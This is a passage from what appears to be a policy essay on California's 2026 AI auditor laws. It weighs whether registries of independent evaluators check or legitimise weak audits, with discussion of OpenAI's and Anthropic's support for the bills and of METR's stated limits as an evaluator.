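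No registry can have caused those failures, because none existed. Four trade groups had used the lack of a framework for auditors as an argument against AB 1405, and the committee concluded that this gap was the main obstacle to compulsory audits. If that is right, the new laws remove one of the industry's better arguments, though it could find others.

So far the pressure has grown. In the same session, legislators passed SB 1119, which requires independent audits of companion chatbots that children use, and sent it to the governor. Within days of signing the two auditor laws, the governor ordered a report on stronger ones. A draft bill in Congress borrows the idea of IVOs but would make the largest developers retain one. The attack on Hugging Face in July and the warnings that followed probably explain more of this growth than the auditor laws do, so a better test of the critics' prediction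 will come when such events are no longer in the news.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bills

Both companies supported SB 813 and AB 1405, as Gizmodo reported with some suspicion.

The timing of OpenAI's endorsement of SB 813 is one reason to suspect that the scheme legitimises the practices it is meant to check. On 24 August 2026, legislators removed the proposed standards commission and the state safety standards from the bill. The Business Software Alliance, whose listed members include OpenAI, welcomed those changes the next day but still opposed the bill. OpenAI endorsed it on 9 September, hours before the governor signed it, and by then it placed no duty on any developer.

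OpenAI had also previously asked California to recognise frameworks from elsewhere, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from its head of global affairs. PYMNTS reports that the letter proposed treating developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. In April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the company backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with protection depending partly on publishing safety reports. A company that takes such positions might well want a credential it could show to a judge.

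The innocent explanation is that the companies changed their minds when the risks became clearer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admits that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of these bills before and attributes the change to a recent jump in capabilities. He calls for mandatory national requirements and says OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments. The company also backed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires annual audits of large developers. Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI, was "pleasantly surprised" by that endorsement, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

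Anthropic's position is harder to explain as an attempt to get an easy endorsement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. That would burden Anthropic far more than either California law.

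Some critics suspect a third motive, to burden smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, made this point about OpenAI's request in August for stricter rules under SB 53. He says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the added costs could create a "moat" around established companies, though he also says the protections may be necessary. The argument fits the auditor laws less well, because they don't require developers to do anything. It would become stronger if customers came to expect an audit that costs several hundred thousand dollars.

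I don't think the public record shows which of these readings is right, and a company can easily have more than one motive. Developers' response to California's November proposals will be more informative than their support for two laws that required nothing of them. It will be hard to accuse a developer of wanting only a badge if it backs licensed IVOs, assigned auditors and unredacted reports to regulators.

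### The case for an imperfect scheme

Without a weak scheme, companies are more likely to check themselves than to face the strong regulator that critics sometimes use as a comparison. The Business Software Alliance still prefers that companies check themselves. CBS News quoted Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as arguing that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

Developers could also quote friendly evaluators long before California had a registry, as HireVue did when it publicised its audit. A registry adds an official number to this kind of audit-washing, but it also gives the state some power over the auditor. Under AB 1405, auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, write down the limits of their work and keep their reports for ten years, and the state can remove them from the registry. A lawyer or investigator who suspects that an audit was a sham will at least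 know where to find the evidence. But these duties depend on enforcement, and New York's officials mostly waited for complaints.

Evaluators can also refuse to be credited with oversight they don't provide. METR has corrected people who believed that it officially oversaw all the leading AI companies and would raise the alarm if something was wrong. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its earlier work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", and says that outside evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access. It also recalls that the group, when it was still part of another non-profit, ARC, said it would need to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning (additional training) before it could reliably judge the risks.

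In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR said it had relied partly on evidence the public couldn't see: internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark each conclusion that depended on this material, so that readers who distrust Anthropic would know which ones to discount.

This is good practice, but it only partly defends the system as a whole. Press releases and news stories often name the evaluator without repeating the disclaimer in its report. METR can also risk disappointing a developer because donors fund its work. A small firm that depends on audit fees may lose clients to evaluators that say less about their own limitations.

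### Can the law prevent a performance?

Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test their models to reassure the public without really trying to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. The Center for Democracy and Technology, however, warns that legal requirements can themselves lead companies to put minimal effort into assessments.

A law can make a developer hire an evaluator, give it access to models and hand over documents, which a voluntary scheme can't do if the developer refuses to join. But a law can't easily make anyone want to look for problems. If it requires only that an audit exist, it makes commercial sense for developers to buy the least demanding one available.

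Compulsory audits in New York and Gujarat achieved little while nobody with power checked their quality. Gujarat's auditors became far more honest in the experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked them, even though the legal duty stayed the same. I think this supports Bauer-Kahan's conclusion only if "strong" means that somebody inspects the audits, not just that the law requires them.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality. This would be a cheaper form of scrutiny. Rivals have the expertise to notice when a test was carelessly done and a commercial reason to point it out, although they might avoid criticising each other in such a small field.

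### When the charge holds

The charge of legitimising poor practice is strongest against a listing that poor evaluators can get almost as easily as good ones, and that people accept when they have the power to demand more. An easy listing that nobody relies on wastes money, but it doesn't shield anyone from tougher demands. People who rely on a listing that is hard to get may still be giving up something better, but they do get real information about the evaluator.

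AB 1405's registry will be easy to enter unless the agency adds checks, so whether it legitimises the practices it is meant to check depends on how others use it. A legislator might vote against licensing IVOs because "auditors are already registered". A court might give weight to an audit without reading its limitations, or a hospital might drop its own tests because the vendor's auditor is registered with the state. Any of these would support the critics. The critics will have been wrong about the registry if legislators instead use it to find out who does this work and how, and then require audits that someone inspects.

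SB 813 could either check the practices it targets or legitimise them, because officials haven't yet decided how demanding designation will be. Its early versions would have met both conditions by law, since courts would have had to accept the certificate and certifiers would have competed to issue it. The enacted version lets a judge ask what the auditor did.
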